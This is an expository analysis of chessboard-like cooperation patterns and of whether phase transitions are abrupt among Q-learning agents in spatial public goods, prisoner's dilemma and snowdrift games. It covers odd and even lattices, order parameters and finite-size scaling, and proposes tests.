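Most of the lattice was a chessboard throughout, and the steps in cooperation came mainly from the walls between boards that did not fit together. When $b$ is below 0.25, a player with at least one defecting neighbour does best to cooperate. Two cooperators can therefore be neighbours along a wall, but two defectors cannot, and Wang and colleagues saw unbroken lines of cooperators there. When $b$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, a player with one defecting neighbour does better by defecting, so some defectors can remain in the walls.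 In the simulations, these defectors broke up the lines of cooperators and lowered the cooperation level.

When the memory held only one answer, large oscillations replaced the chessboard pattern. All players in a region of defectors remembered that cooperating would have been better, so they all cooperated in the next round. They then remembered that defecting would have been better and switched back together. A longer memory makes this simultaneous switching less likely because players with the same recent experience can still choose differently. In the model of Ding and colleagues, a high learning rate has a related effect because it makes players react too strongly to what their neighbours have just done.

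### Chessboards in the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, as in the public goods game, defecting earns at least as much as cooperating, whatever the partner does. A chessboard can still appear if players value more than just their own payoffs. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, gave Q-learners on a square lattice information about their neighbours' payoffs. Cooperation increased, and a chessboard emerged at the right strength of information sharing. *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation* describes a similar pattern among learners whose rewards depended partly on their neighbours' payoffs and who remembered only their own last action.

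A simple calculation shows how shared payoffs can have this effect. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.6 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Players learn from a reward that combines 80% of their own payoff with 20% of their partner's. Against a cooperator, defecting is then worth 1.28 and cooperating 1, while against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.32 and defecting 0. Each player does best by doing the opposite of their partner, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a snowdrift game. If the two payoffs count equally, defecting against a cooperator is worth only 0.8, so cooperation is always better and a chessboard has no advantage. These numbers don't come from either model, but they show why only an intermediate amount of sharing might produce a chessboard.

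Reputation can have the same effect. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, studied 40,000 learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each learner's reward gives weight $\theta$ to reputation and $1 - \theta$ to payoff. Cooperation raises reputation and defection lowers it, and learners whose reputation is below their neighbours' average explore more.

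In the example they analysed, mutual cooperation pays 1 per neighbour and defecting against a cooperator pays 1.5. Compared with defecting, cooperating adds $0.24\,\theta$ to the reward through reputation and costs $0.5\,(1-\theta)$ for each cooperating neighbour. It is therefore the better choice if the number of cooperating neighbours is below

$$n^* = \frac{0.48\,\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

At $\theta = 0.6$, $n^*$ is 0.72. A player surrounded by defectors should cooperate and a player surrounded by cooperators should defect, as on a chessboard. At $\theta = 0.9$, $n^*$ is 4.32, which is more than the four neighbours a player has, so cooperation is always better. The simulations showed a chessboard at $\theta = 0.6$ and almost full cooperation at $\theta = 0.9$.

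The calculation does not explain why the chessboard disappears when reputation has little weight. At $\theta = 0.1$, $n^*$ is 0.05, so, as at $\theta = 0.6$, a player should cooperate only if it has no cooperating neighbours. Yet the simulations produced mostly defectors with small clusters of cooperators. One difference is that the advantage of cooperating among defectors is only 0.024 at $\theta = 0.1$, compared with 0.144 at $\theta = 0.6$. Exploration by neighbours may easily hide such a small advantage.

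At $\theta = 0.6$, a cooperator's neighbour was a defector with probability 0.969, and a defector's neighbour was a cooperator with probability 0.952. Each neighbouring cooperator-defector pair is counted once from each side, so these probabilities imply that cooperators make up just under half the population. Li, Zhu and colleagues report about 60% cooperators in the chessboard state and attribute the excess over half to low-reputation players who become cooperators through exploration. But if 60% of players cooperate, at most two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours can be defectors on average, so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same state.

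Players on this board also kept their roles from round to round, as the Cohen's kappa values for their transitions show. They did so without knowing what their neighbours had done, so a chessboard does not require other-regarding states like those in the public goods model.

### Measuring chessboard order

A visual impression of a map is a poor way to compare boards, so Li, Zhu and colleagues used a staggered order parameter. Each player has a long-run cooperation rate $\rho_i$ and a position with coordinates $x_i$ and $y_i$. For $N$ players,

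$$M = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (2\rho_i - 1)\,(-1)^{x_i + y_i}\right|.$$

The first factor turns the rate into a number from −1 to 1. The second is $+1$ on one colour of the board and $-1$ on the other. On a perfect chessboard, all the products have the same sign and $M = 1$. If everyone has the same rate, the products on the two colours cancel and $M = 0$ on any lattice with equal numbers of sites of each colour.

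Two examples with 16 players show what the measure can detect:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In board $A$, a rate of 0.8 gives $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$ on a positive site, and a rate of 0.2 gives $-0.6$ on a negative site. All 16 products are 0.6, so $M = 0.6$. If one player changed its rate from 0.2 to 0.8, its product would become $-0.6$ and $M$ would fall to $(15 - 1) \times 0.6/16 = 0.525$.

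Board $B$ has two domains with opposite colours. The left half contributes $8 \times 0.6$ to the sum and the right half contributes $-8 \times 0.6$, so $M = 0$, yet 24 of the 32 pairs of neighbours have opposite rates. A low $M$ can therefore mean that there is no order, or that ordered patches cancel each other, as they might in the blurred maps at $\hat r = 0.54$ and 0.84.

The correlation between the long-run rates of neighbouring players distinguishes these cases. It is −1 for board $A$, −0.5 for board $B$ and about zero for a large random arrangement. Li, Zhu and colleagues also calculated this correlation and found that it was close to −1 at $\theta = 0.6$, while the correlation between diagonal neighbours was close to 1. As they raised $\theta$, the staggered order parameter started small, peaked at intermediate values of $\theta$ and fell again as the population approached full cooperation.

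## Why does the chessboard pattern help cooperation at one transition and hinder it at the other?

Maps and correlations can show that a chessboard pattern exists, but not whether it changes how much players cooperate. Testing this requires populations that differ in little except whether the pattern fits. Li and colleagues had such populations in lattices with even and odd sides, because a perfect chessboard fits only on the even-sided ones.

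### Odd and even lattices

Players on odd lattices cooperated less than players on even ones below $\hat r = 0.803$ and more above it. In the moderate regime, the reduction in cooperation was largest on small odd lattices. (One sentence in the paper reverses this size trend, which contradicts the paper's description of the curves.) The chessboard pattern therefore seems to raise the level cooperation reaches after the first transition and to hinder cooperation at the second.

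Comparing lattices with odd and even sides is a fairly good natural experiment. Anything that changes smoothly with size should give a lattice with a side of 19 a cooperation level between those of lattices with sides of 18 and 20. If cooperation is lower on odd lattices than on both of their even neighbours, the cause must be something that alternates with the side length, and the obvious candidate is whether the chessboard pattern fits the lattice.

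Li and colleagues conjecture that the crossing point is the second threshold. This is plausible because cooperation also rises steeply there. However, the crossing point is where an odd side has no net effect, and the population's behaviour need not change most at that value.

Small odd lattices should suffer most for a geometric reason. Every row and every column of an odd lattice must contain at least one pair of neighbours with the same role. With $L$ rows and $L$ columns, at least $2L$ of the $2L^2$ pairs of neighbours match, which is a share of $1/L$:

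| Side of the lattice | Pairs of neighbours | Pairs that must match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 162 | 18 | 11.1% |
| 19 | 722 | 38 | 5.3% |
| 29 | 1,682 | 58 | 3.4% |
| 99 | 19,602 | 198 | 1.0% |

The matching pairs can lie along one row and one column or along a diagonal. In Li and colleagues' maps for sides of 19 and 29, they lie along the diagonal. This arrangement disturbs fewer players. On the lattice with a side of 19, it gives 38 players two matching neighbours each, while pairs along a row and a column would give 72 players at least one.

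All the players along a diagonal break also have the same role, which gives that role $L$ more players than the other. With the contribution rates that Li and colleagues measured at $\hat r = 0.72$, this imbalance alone would raise or lower average cooperation by only 0.6 percentage points on a lattice with a side of 19. Any larger gap between odd and even lattices must come from players changing how often they contribute.

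### Two classes of player

Li and colleagues sorted players by whether their group cooperated more or less than the neighbouring groups. At $\hat r = 0.72$, initiators contributed 36.2% of the time if their group cooperated more and 58.35% of the time if it cooperated less. At $\hat r = 0.84$, the two rates were almost equal.

At 0.72, initiators in the more cooperative groups contributed much less than the others, and the sorting cannot have produced this difference. An initiator's own choice makes up a fifth of its group's cooperation level, so if players on the lattice differed only by chance, initiators in the more cooperative groups would contribute slightly more than the others.

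But even the clearest chessboard pattern is weak. If every player on an even lattice contributed at one of these two rates, the staggered order parameter would be the difference between them, 0.22, compared with 1 for a perfect chessboard. If players also contributed at the same rates in their neighbours' games, the two kinds of group would have cooperation levels of 0.54 and 0.41. Infrequent contributors would earn 1.58 per round from the games they initiate, and frequent contributors would earn 0.88.

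### From free-riding to joint contribution

Li and colleagues also looked for local modes, the states or short sequences of states that recur most often in a group. In the dominant modes at 0.72, the initiator free-rides while three or four participants contribute. The chessboard pattern makes this situation common around infrequent contributors. If all choices were independent and made at the rates above, an infrequent contributor would free-ride on three or four others in 29% of rounds, compared with 6% for a frequent contributor.

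As $\hat r$ rises, joint contribution replaces these modes. Free-riding still earns more in a single round at every $\hat r$ below 1, so initiators can learn to join in only if free-riding lowers their later payoffs.

A rough calculation gives the size of that later cost. Suppose that when an initiator contributes instead of free-riding, the other four members together make $\Delta$ more contributions in the next round, on average. Ignoring exploration and everything after that round, contributing is better if

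$$1 - \hat r < \gamma\,\hat r\,\Delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta > \frac{1-\hat r}{\gamma\,\hat r}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, this is the turn-taking condition for the first threshold, where one participant contributes in return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the required response shrinks quickly as $\hat r$ rises:

| $\hat r$ | Extra contributions needed in the next round |
|---|---|
| 0.534 | 0.97 |
| 0.72 | 0.43 |
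| 0.803 | 0.27 |
| 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Near the first threshold, a contribution has to bring almost one full contribution in return, while near the second only about one contribution in four has to do so. These figures do not predict either threshold, because $\Delta$ depends on what the other players have learned.

Li and colleagues also found cyclic modes, in which a group passes through several states and returns to where it began. They conjecture that these cycles erode free-riding. Judging by the calculation, the cycles might do so because an initiator who free-rides on several contributors does not keep all of them, and at high $\hat r$ even an occasional loss outweighs the small gain from free-riding. But the conjecture is based on which modes occur, and a cycle could instead be a by-product of players already giving up free-riding. To decide between the two, one would have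 to follow individual tables and check whether the value of free-riding falls after a group enters a cycle.

### Why the effect might change sign

The simplest interpretation is that the chessboard pattern keeps cooperation at a middling level. Below 0.803, where universal cooperation would be unstable, the pattern helps by sustaining some frequent contributors who would otherwise learn to free-ride. It hinders cooperation above 0.803, where universal cooperation would be stable, because it keeps some infrequent contributors from learning to contribute more often. No experiment has yet tested this interpretation directly.

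The $\Delta$ calculation suggests one way the chessboard pattern could protect free-riders. An infrequent contributor is surrounded by frequent ones. If they keep contributing whatever it does, it loses little in the next round by free-riding and has no reason to change. In a population without lasting roles, its neighbours might respond more to what it does.

The snowdrift game provides a close parallel. Amaral and colleagues used a rule under which players compare their earnings with what they would earn by switching, ignoring their neighbours' payoffs. On the square lattice, a static chessboard formed and half the players cooperated across the game's full range of payoffs. On the triangular lattice, where a chessboard cannot fit, about 35% cooperated for some payoffs and about 65% for others. Compared with the triangular lattice, the chessboard therefore raised cooperation in the first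 case and lowered it in the second.

Amaral and colleagues also explain what determines the direction of the effect. On the triangular lattice, a frustrated player has three cooperating and three defecting neighbours. If mutual cooperation yields 1, mutual defection yields 0, cooperating with a defector yields $S$ and defecting against a cooperator yields $T$, the frustrated player gets $3 + 3S$ by cooperating and $3T$ by defecting. It therefore does better by cooperating if $S > T - 1$. In the simulations, the boundary between the two levels of cooperation lay exactly on the line $S = T - 1$.

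Something similar could happen on an odd lattice in the public goods game. A player on a diagonal break has two neighbours of each role, so its surroundings do not push it firmly towards either. Such players may mostly learn to free-ride below 0.803 and to contribute above it, which would explain why the crossing point is there.

The parallel is limited because a chessboard arrangement in itself raises the population's total payoff in the snowdrift game but not in the public goods game. In the snowdrift game as Ding and colleagues define it, a pair of drivers earns 2 in total if at least one shovels and nothing if neither does. When half the players cooperate and are placed at random, a quarter of the pairs earn nothing, whereas on a chessboard every pair includes a cooperator. In the public goods game, each contribution adds $r - 1$ to the population's total payoff, wherever the contributor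 is. The chessboard can therefore raise total payoffs only by changing how often players contribute, so its effect must come from what they learn.

The reputation model of Li, Zhu and colleagues is also consistent with a moderate level of cooperation. When reputation had an intermediate weight, cooperation fell as the temptation to defect grew, then levelled off near 0.6. A map of the results had regions of low, moderate and high cooperation, with the chessboard pattern in the moderate region. A stronger temptation enlarged the moderate region and shrank the high one.

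Li, Zhu and colleagues, however, argue that the spread of cooperation suppresses the chessboard pattern, whereas in the public goods game the pattern is supposed to hold back the spread of cooperation. Both could be true, and measuring cooperation and order in the same population cannot distinguish them, because the pattern fades as cooperation rises in either case. Comparing lattices with odd and even side lengths is more informative because the side length is fixed before the players learn anything.

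### What the comparison leaves open

The odd and even curves differ in the level of cooperation past the first threshold, but they do not show that the chessboard pattern moves the threshold itself. The formula $1/(1+\gamma q)$ predicts the threshold closely, although it includes neither the lattice size nor any pattern. It is therefore more accurate to say that the chessboard pattern strengthens cooperation after the first transition than that it causes the transition.

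The evidence is also weaker for the second transition than for the first. At 0.84, the two classes contribute at nearly the same rate. Neighbouring groups also gain and lose cooperation together, which is evidence against a strong chessboard pattern whose high and low sites keep swapping places and so disappear in long averages. Yet odd lattices still cooperate more than even ones above 0.803. Either a very weak chessboard pattern is enough to hold cooperation back, or the pattern matters mainly just above the threshold, or an odd side length helps cooperation there for some other reason.

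One such reason could be the break in the pattern itself. An odd side prevents a perfect chessboard and also introduces a line of players with matching neighbours. These players could change total cooperation even if the chessboard pattern elsewhere had no effect on it.

Research on magnets shows that a break in an alternating pattern can affect distant sites. *The fate of local order in topologically frustrated spin chains* (2021) notes that a classical ring with an odd number of alternating spins has one defect, which can be at any site. In some quantum chains, according to *The Frustration of being Odd* (2019), the moving defect flips every spin it passes and reduces the order parameter to zero, even in the limit of an infinite chain. A break that moved across a small lattice of learners would similarly make players change roles everywhere, although learners are not quantum spins. On the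 lattices with sides of 19 and 29, the diagonal is visible in long-run averages, so the break must have stayed in roughly the same place for much of the run.

But an odd side does not always change cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cellar Automaton based on Dilemmma Games with Selfish Strategy*, Toyota (2005) studied the game of chicken, which has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift game. Players switched whenever the opposite action would have earned more. With an even side and little randomness, a chessboard formed and half the players cooperated. An odd side made a complete chessboard impossible, but the statistical properties stayed the same. So a misfit at the edges is not enough to produce the gap that Li and colleagues found.

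### Experiments that would separate the causes

A simple control would keep 400 players on a lattice with 20 rows and 20 columns, but join its right edge to its left edge one row higher. A path that goes once round the lattice and then one step down would return to its start after 21 steps. Because 21 is odd, a perfect chessboard would no longer fit. Every player would still have four neighbours, and every group would still have five members. If cooperation changed as it does on odd lattices, the cause would be frustration rather than the number of players.

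Amaral and colleagues varied frustration through diagonal links, also at a fixed lattice size, and found that even a little frustration destroyed the chessboard's long-range order. Their method suits the public goods game less well, because an extra link would also enlarge the groups and add states to the players' tables.

The shifted edge still creates a break, so another experiment would have to change the chessboard pattern without one. On an even lattice, players on black squares could receive a small bonus for each contribution, while players on white squares pay an equal charge. This would strengthen the pattern without changing the average incentive to contribute. *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies in evolutionary games* (2015) also uses rules that depend on square colour, with players on the two colours taking opposite sides in a matching-pennies game. If the interpretation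 above is right, the bonus and charge should raise total cooperation at $\hat r = 0.72$ and lower it just above 0.803. The result would not be conclusive, because contributors might respond more strongly to the bonus than free-riders do to the charge.

To avoid that problem, the program could swap the Q-tables of random pairs of adjacent players on an even lattice at regular intervals. Adjacent players are on opposite colours, so frequent swaps would spread each kind of table over the whole lattice and remove the chessboard pattern. A control run would swap the tables of diagonal neighbours equally often. These players are on the same colour, so the pattern could survive a similar disturbance. If the pattern itself matters, swaps between adjacent players should produce less cooperation than diagonal swaps at 0.72, and more just above 0.803. If the gap between odd and even lattices comes only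 from the break, both kinds of swap should produce about as much cooperation as each other.

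## Are the two transitions truly abrupt, and how can one tell?

Li and colleagues describe the first transition in two incompatible ways. They report "two abrupt transitions" in cooperation in their summary, but their analysis of the first threshold concludes that the transition there is continuous and that cooperation emerges gradually as $\hat r$ rises. They base this conclusion on the threshold formula and on the finding that, just above the threshold, cooperation is higher on small even lattices than on large ones. They do not say whether the second transition is continuous.

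### How a continuous curve can look like a jump

Past a continuous transition, the order parameter grows as the distance from the transition raised to a power $\beta$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the curve resembles a jump. The table gives the order parameter at two small distances, as a share of its value at distance 1.

| System | $\beta$ | At 1/100 of the distance | At one millionth of the distance |
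|---|---|---|---|
| Directed percolation in two dimensions | 0.584 | 7% | 0.03% |
| Magnet on a square lattice (Ising model) | 0.125 | 56% | 18% |
| Explosive percolation | 0.0555 | 77% | 46% |

Specialists once mistook a continuous transition, explosive percolation, for an abrupt one. In this process, links join the nodes of a network one at a time under a rule that delays the growth of large clusters. When a giant cluster forms, it grows so quickly that researchers reported a discontinuous transition in 2009. A year later, *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous* (2010) showed analytically and numerically that the growth follows a power law. Its exponent, given in the table, is so small that no ordinary plot would have distinguished the growth from a jump.

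### Changing the size of the lattice

The usual approach is to repeat a simulation on lattices of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), a set of lecture notes, explains it through the correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which fluctuations in different places are related. Near a continuous transition, this length grows as $|t|^{-\nu}$, where $t$ is the relative distance from the threshold. Once it reaches the side of the lattice, $L$, the curve rounds off. If the cooperation level $\rho$ is the order parameter, it should then follow

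$$\rho(t,L) = L^{-\beta/\nu}\, g\!\left(t\,L^{1/\nu}\right),$$

with the same function $g$ for every large lattice. Plotting $\rho L^{\beta/\nu}$ against $tL^{1/\nu}$ should therefore place the results from all lattices on one curve. At a discontinuous transition, a square lattice typically smears the jump over a range that shrinks as $1/L^2$. At a crossover, the correlation length stays finite, and the curves stop changing once the lattice is much larger than that length.

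The method needs large lattices. In the lecture notes, lattices with sides of 64 to 512 give excellent exponents for the square-lattice magnet, which has a known exact solution. Including lattices with a side of 32 makes the fit noticeably worse, even though this magnet is unusually well behaved. Li and colleagues ran most of their simulations on lattices with a side of 30.

### Fluctuations of the cooperation level

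The cooperation level also fluctuates from round to round, and the size of these fluctuations is informative. For $N$ players, a common measure is

$$\chi = N\left(\langle\rho^2\rangle - \langle\rho\rangle^2\right),$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over a long run. If distant players behave independently, the variance of $\rho$ falls as $1/N$ and $\chi$ does not depend on the size of the lattice. At a transition, $\chi$ has a peak that grows with the lattice:

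| Type of change | Growth of the peak when the side doubles |
|---|---|
| Jump | 4 times |
| Continuous, as in the square-lattice magnet | 3.4 times |
| Continuous, as in directed percolation | 1.3 times |
| Crossover | None, once the lattice is large enough |

Particle physicists used this test to identify the crossover in hot nuclear matter. According to *Lattice QCD*, the peak grows in proportion to the volume in a simplified theory without quarks, which therefore has a discontinuous transition. The peak does not grow when quarks are included at their real masses. *Critical point in the QCD phase diagram* (2015) applied the same test to matter in an extremely strong magnetic field. The larger of the two simulated volumes was 3.4 times the smaller, so a discontinuous transition would have made the peak more than three times as high. The peak's height stayed the same, which again indicated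 a crossover.

In the public goods game, a directed percolation transition is easy to confuse with a crossover on a lattice that is still too small, because doubling the lattice would raise the peak by only a third.

### The Binder cumulant and two-peaked histograms

The Binder cumulant condenses the distribution of the order parameter into one number. In the form used by Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, it is

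$$U_L = 1 - \frac{\langle\rho^4\rangle}{3\,\langle\rho^2\rangle^2}.$$

In a magnet, with the magnetisation in place of $\rho$, the cumulant $U_L$ approaches 0 in the disordered phase and 2/3 in the ordered phase. At a continuous transition, the powers of $L$ in its numerator and denominator cancel, so the curves for different lattice sizes cross at the threshold. If they do not cross, the change may be a crossover, as *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes. At a discontinuous transition, $U_L$ has a sharp minimum because the system spends part of its time in each of two phases.

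$U_L$ is near 0.67 when a population stays close to one cooperation level. If it alternates between levels of 0.01 and 0.30, $U_L$ falls to 0.33 when the population spends half its time at each, and to −2.3 when the population spends only a tenth of its time at the higher level. The dip is easy to see when one of the two levels is close to zero. With levels of 0.5 and 0.7, however, $U_L$ falls only to about 0.63, so one could easily miss a jump at the second threshold using this form of the cumulant.

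A histogram of $\rho$ would show such a jump more clearly, with one peak for each phase. As the lattice grows, the peaks should become narrower and the valley between them deeper, while the peaks stay a finite distance apart. Two peaks on a single small lattice are not enough to establish a discontinuous transition. *The Nature of Explosive Percolation Phase Transition* (2010) examined histograms for explosive percolation, which is a continuous transition, and found size effects like those of a discontinuous one.

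Saif and Gade applied the cumulant to a spatial prisoner's dilemma in which each player copied its most successful neighbour with probability $p$ in each round. All players ended up defecting unless $p$ exceeded a critical value. The cumulant had a clear minimum, which approached $p = 0.868$ as the lattice grew. The remaining distance was proportional to $1/L^2$, as expected for an abrupt transition. Just below the transition, cooperation lasted a very long time and then suddenly collapsed.

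The minimum alone would have been weaker evidence, because a continuous transition can also produce one on a finite lattice. This can happen when runs that have reached the absorbing state of universal defection are combined with runs that still contain cooperators. The problem does not arise when learners explore, because there is then no absorbing state.

### Hysteresis and nucleation

A jump between two stable states also produces hysteresis, so raising $\hat r$ slowly and then lowering it, without resetting the players, should give two curves that form a loop. The population leaves the old phase only after a nucleus forms, which is a patch of the new phase large enough to grow instead of disappearing.

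Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, found such a loop in a public goods game without spatial structure. Each of their 1,024 players had one inherited probability of contributing and another of punishing free-riders. If contributors punish with probability $\pi$, each free-rider's fine is set by $\beta$ and the punisher's cost by $\gamma$ (these symbols have different meanings here than elsewhere), then contributing has an advantage when

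$$\hat r - 1 + \beta\pi - \pi(\beta+\gamma)\,\rho_D > 0,$$

where $\rho_D$ is the fraction of free-riders. With $\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\pi = 0.5$, a population of contributors resists a few free-riders above $r = 3$, while a few contributors can invade free-riders only above $r = 5.5$. Either population can persist between these values.

In Hintze and Adami's simulations, punishment evolved along with cooperation. When they lowered $r$, cooperation collapsed near 4.15, but when they raised it, free-riding lasted well beyond that value. Near the transition, they expect the population to switch back and forth between cooperation and free-riding. Once free-riders are rare, punishing has almost no effect on anyone's payoff, so the tendency to punish drifts and can become weak enough for free-riders to return.

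A small loop also appeared without punishment, where the formula gives no range in which both populations persist. This loop probably comes from lag, since the population needs time to adapt after each change in $r$. Lag is an even greater concern with Q-learners because their tables keep estimates from earlier values of $\hat r$. Sweeping more slowly is one way to check, because a loop caused by lag closes once each step lasts longer than the population needs to adapt. A loop caused by nucleation can also narrow, but much more slowly, because the transition depends on a rare event.

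Different outcomes from different starting points do not prove that two phases exist. Takiguchi and Nemoto note that when imitators almost ignore payoffs, the initial fraction of contributors can influence which strategy takes over a finite network more than $r$ does. Chance then eliminates one of the strategies, and no barrier keeps the population in either phase.

### Jumps among Q-learners

Q-learners can produce both continuous and discontinuous transitions. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had 10,000 Q-learners on a square lattice play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators sometimes paid to fine defecting neighbours. The learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate matched those of Li and colleagues. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation increased continuously with the fine. When the cost was high, cooperation stayed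 near zero as the fine increased, then jumped to a high level. At a cost of 0.4, cooperation died out with a fine of 0.62 and recovered with a fine of 0.63.

In two runs with identical parameters, including a higher cost of 0.525 and a fine of 1, cooperation first declined and small clusters of cooperators formed. The clusters then grew, merged and took over the lattice in one run but vanished in the other. Sweeping the cost up and down produced a hysteresis loop.

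The players' tables show why clusters could grow. On average, players learned to cooperate if at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood, themselves included, had cooperated, and to defect otherwise. A defector on the straight edge of a cluster has one cooperating neighbour, so a second neighbour cooperating by accident is enough to make it switch. When Zhao and colleagues started a run with a round patch of cooperators, the patch expanded steadily.

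*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* reports two jumps and three levels of cooperation, as in the three regimes of Li and colleagues. In each round, a player either used its Q-table or, with some probability, followed a fixed rule to cooperate only if at least three players in the neighbourhood had cooperated. As the probability of using the rule rose, cooperation fell from about 0.75 to 0.25 near a probability of 0.33, and then to almost zero near 0.41. The histogram had two peaks, and both transitions had a range in which either outcome was possible.

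The same study compared lattices with sides of 100 to 300. The positions of the jumps and the levels of cooperation did not change with size, but the large oscillations near the first jump almost disappeared on the larger lattices. These oscillations came from clusters of defectors that grew and shrank, and on a large lattice many such clusters average out. A crossover could also give curves that do not depend on size, so the two peaks and the dependence on the starting point are stronger evidence for jumps.

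### Slow relaxation

Populations also respond more slowly near a transition. The autocorrelation time measures how long the cooperation level stays correlated with its earlier values. At a continuous transition, it grows as a power of the lattice's side length. At a discontinuous one, the time to switch between phases grows much faster, because arrangements intermediate between the two phases are less likely on larger lattices. At a crossover, the autocorrelation time stops growing with lattice size.

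*Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* recommends estimating errors by dividing a run into blocks much longer than this time and comparing their averages. Shorter blocks make the error bars too small. Li and colleagues averaged the cooperation curve over $10^6$ steps, but at $\hat r = 0.60$ neighbouring groups were still exchanging high and low cooperation on that timescale. Total cooperation can settle faster than cooperation in individual groups, so the curve may still be accurate, but a single stretch of $10^6$ steps may be too short for a reliable histogram.

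Nucleation can take longer still. In the reputation model of *Emergence of cooperation*, cooperators on one side of a discontinuous transition took about $1.5 \times 10^8$ steps to spread across the lattice, whereas on the other side they died out within $10^5$ steps. Stopping the first run early would have placed the transition at the wrong value.

### The first threshold

The threshold formula of Li and colleagues gives the value of $\hat r$ at which contributing and free-riding are equally valuable, but not how many players change their behaviour there, so it cannot show that the first transition is continuous. In randomly formed groups of imitators, the payoff difference also passes smoothly through zero at $\hat r = 1$, yet cooperation jumps from 0 to 1. Except when exploring, a Q-learner takes the action with the higher entry in its Q-table, however small the difference, so a tiny change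 in $\hat r$ could reverse many choices at once. Fluctuations in the Q-tables would make this change more gradual, because players would switch at slightly different values of $\hat r$.

The effect of lattice size is better evidence of a continuous transition. Li and colleagues found more cooperation at the threshold on small lattices, as expected of the order parameter in a continuous transition. But the chessboard pattern could also explain this. It raises cooperation in the moderate regime, and just above the threshold it forms separate patches. On a small even lattice, one patch can cover a larger share of the players, which could raise cooperation whether or not the transition is continuous.

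The shape of the curve, however, suggests either a jump or a continuous rise much steeper than the usual one for imitators. The cooperation level is about 0.30 at $\hat r = 0.54$ and about 0.47 at $\hat r = 0.72$. If the threshold is 0.533, the second value of $\hat r$ is 27 times as far from it as the first, but cooperation is only 1.6 times as high. A power law through these two points would have an exponent of about 0.14. With the exponent of directed percolation, cooperation would be seven times as high at the second point as at the first. This comparison is rough because a power law holds only close to a threshold.

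Random exploration keeps contributions at about $\varepsilon/2$ of all choices, or 0.5%, even when there is otherwise no cooperation. Hinrichsen explains that spontaneous creation of this kind destroys the absorbing state in directed percolation, and with it the transition. *Universal scaling behavior of directed percolation and the pair contact process* shows in simulations that with creation rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the density rises smoothly through the threshold instead of vanishing there. If the first transition belonged to this class, exploration would turn it into a crossover.

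The rounding should then be easy to see. In two-dimensional directed percolation, its width grows roughly as the creation rate to the power 0.46. At a rate of 0.5%, the width is several per cent of the threshold value, although the exact figure depends on the model. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, cooperation rises from almost nothing to about 0.30 as $\hat r$ increases by only 1.5%, from 0.532 to 0.54. Accidental contributions thus seem to blur the transition less than they would in directed percolation.

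A jump can persist with a little exploration. According to Saif and Gade, a small rate of spontaneous creation removes a continuous transition into an absorbing state but not a discontinuous one, and they still found hysteresis when they kept a minimum of 0.05% cooperators. Zhao and colleagues found jumps at the same exploration rate that Li and colleagues used. But stronger randomness can hide a jump. Without punishment, Hintze and Adami's theory predicts a jump at $r = 5$, but their simulated curve rose gradually with a mutation rate of 2%.

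The time courses also resemble those near a discontinuous transition. Just above the first threshold, cooperation falls and then rebounds, as it did in the runs of Zhao and colleagues where clusters had to form first. In their runs with a lower cost of punishment, outside the range where either outcome was possible, cooperators increased from the start. The similarity is only suggestive, since learners may also free-ride early on because their tables contain little information about future payoffs.

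This evidence fits a jump that exploration slightly smooths at least as well as it fits the continuous transition that Li and colleagues infer. They started every population with table entries near zero, so their runs would not reveal a second stable state. One could test for such a state by training a population at $\hat r = 0.60$, then lowering $\hat r$ to 0.532 and seeing whether cooperation survives. If it lasts much longer than the tables take to adapt, and longer still on larger lattices, the transition is probably discontinuous.

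### The second threshold

Near $\hat r = 0.803$, the cooperation level on even lattices hardly depends on their size, so it is unlikely to be the order parameter of a continuous transition there. This weak size dependence fits a crossover, but a jump is also possible, because a lattice with a side of 30 should smear a jump over a range of $\hat r$ on the order of 1/900, and the curves for different sizes would coincide outside this range.

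The crossing of the curves for odd and even lattices does not settle whether the transitions are abrupt. It resembles the crossing of Binder cumulants, which occurs at a continuous transition because the effects of lattice size cancel in the ratio. Those effects do not cancel in the cooperation level itself, so its curves can cross without any transition.

Li and colleagues conjecture that populations above the second threshold avoid the rapid early decline. If a population has only one stable state, it eventually reaches the same cooperation level whichever path it takes. The early decline can therefore determine the final level only if two states are stable, which would make a jump likely. One could test this by starting a population at $\hat r = 0.82$ with tables trained at 0.72. If it reaches the same level as a fresh population, the early decline results from the lower $\hat r$ but does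 not cause the lower cooperation.

### Transitions in the chessboard pattern

The chessboard pattern provides the strongest case for a true phase transition. On an even lattice, the frequent contributors can occupy either the black or the white squares, and the rules of the game favour neither. A population that settles on one arrangement breaks this symmetry. On an infinite lattice, the staggered order parameter is zero without chessboard order and positive with it. A curve that is exactly zero over a whole range cannot become positive without a singular point, so if the order extends across an infinite lattice, it must begin and end at true transitions.

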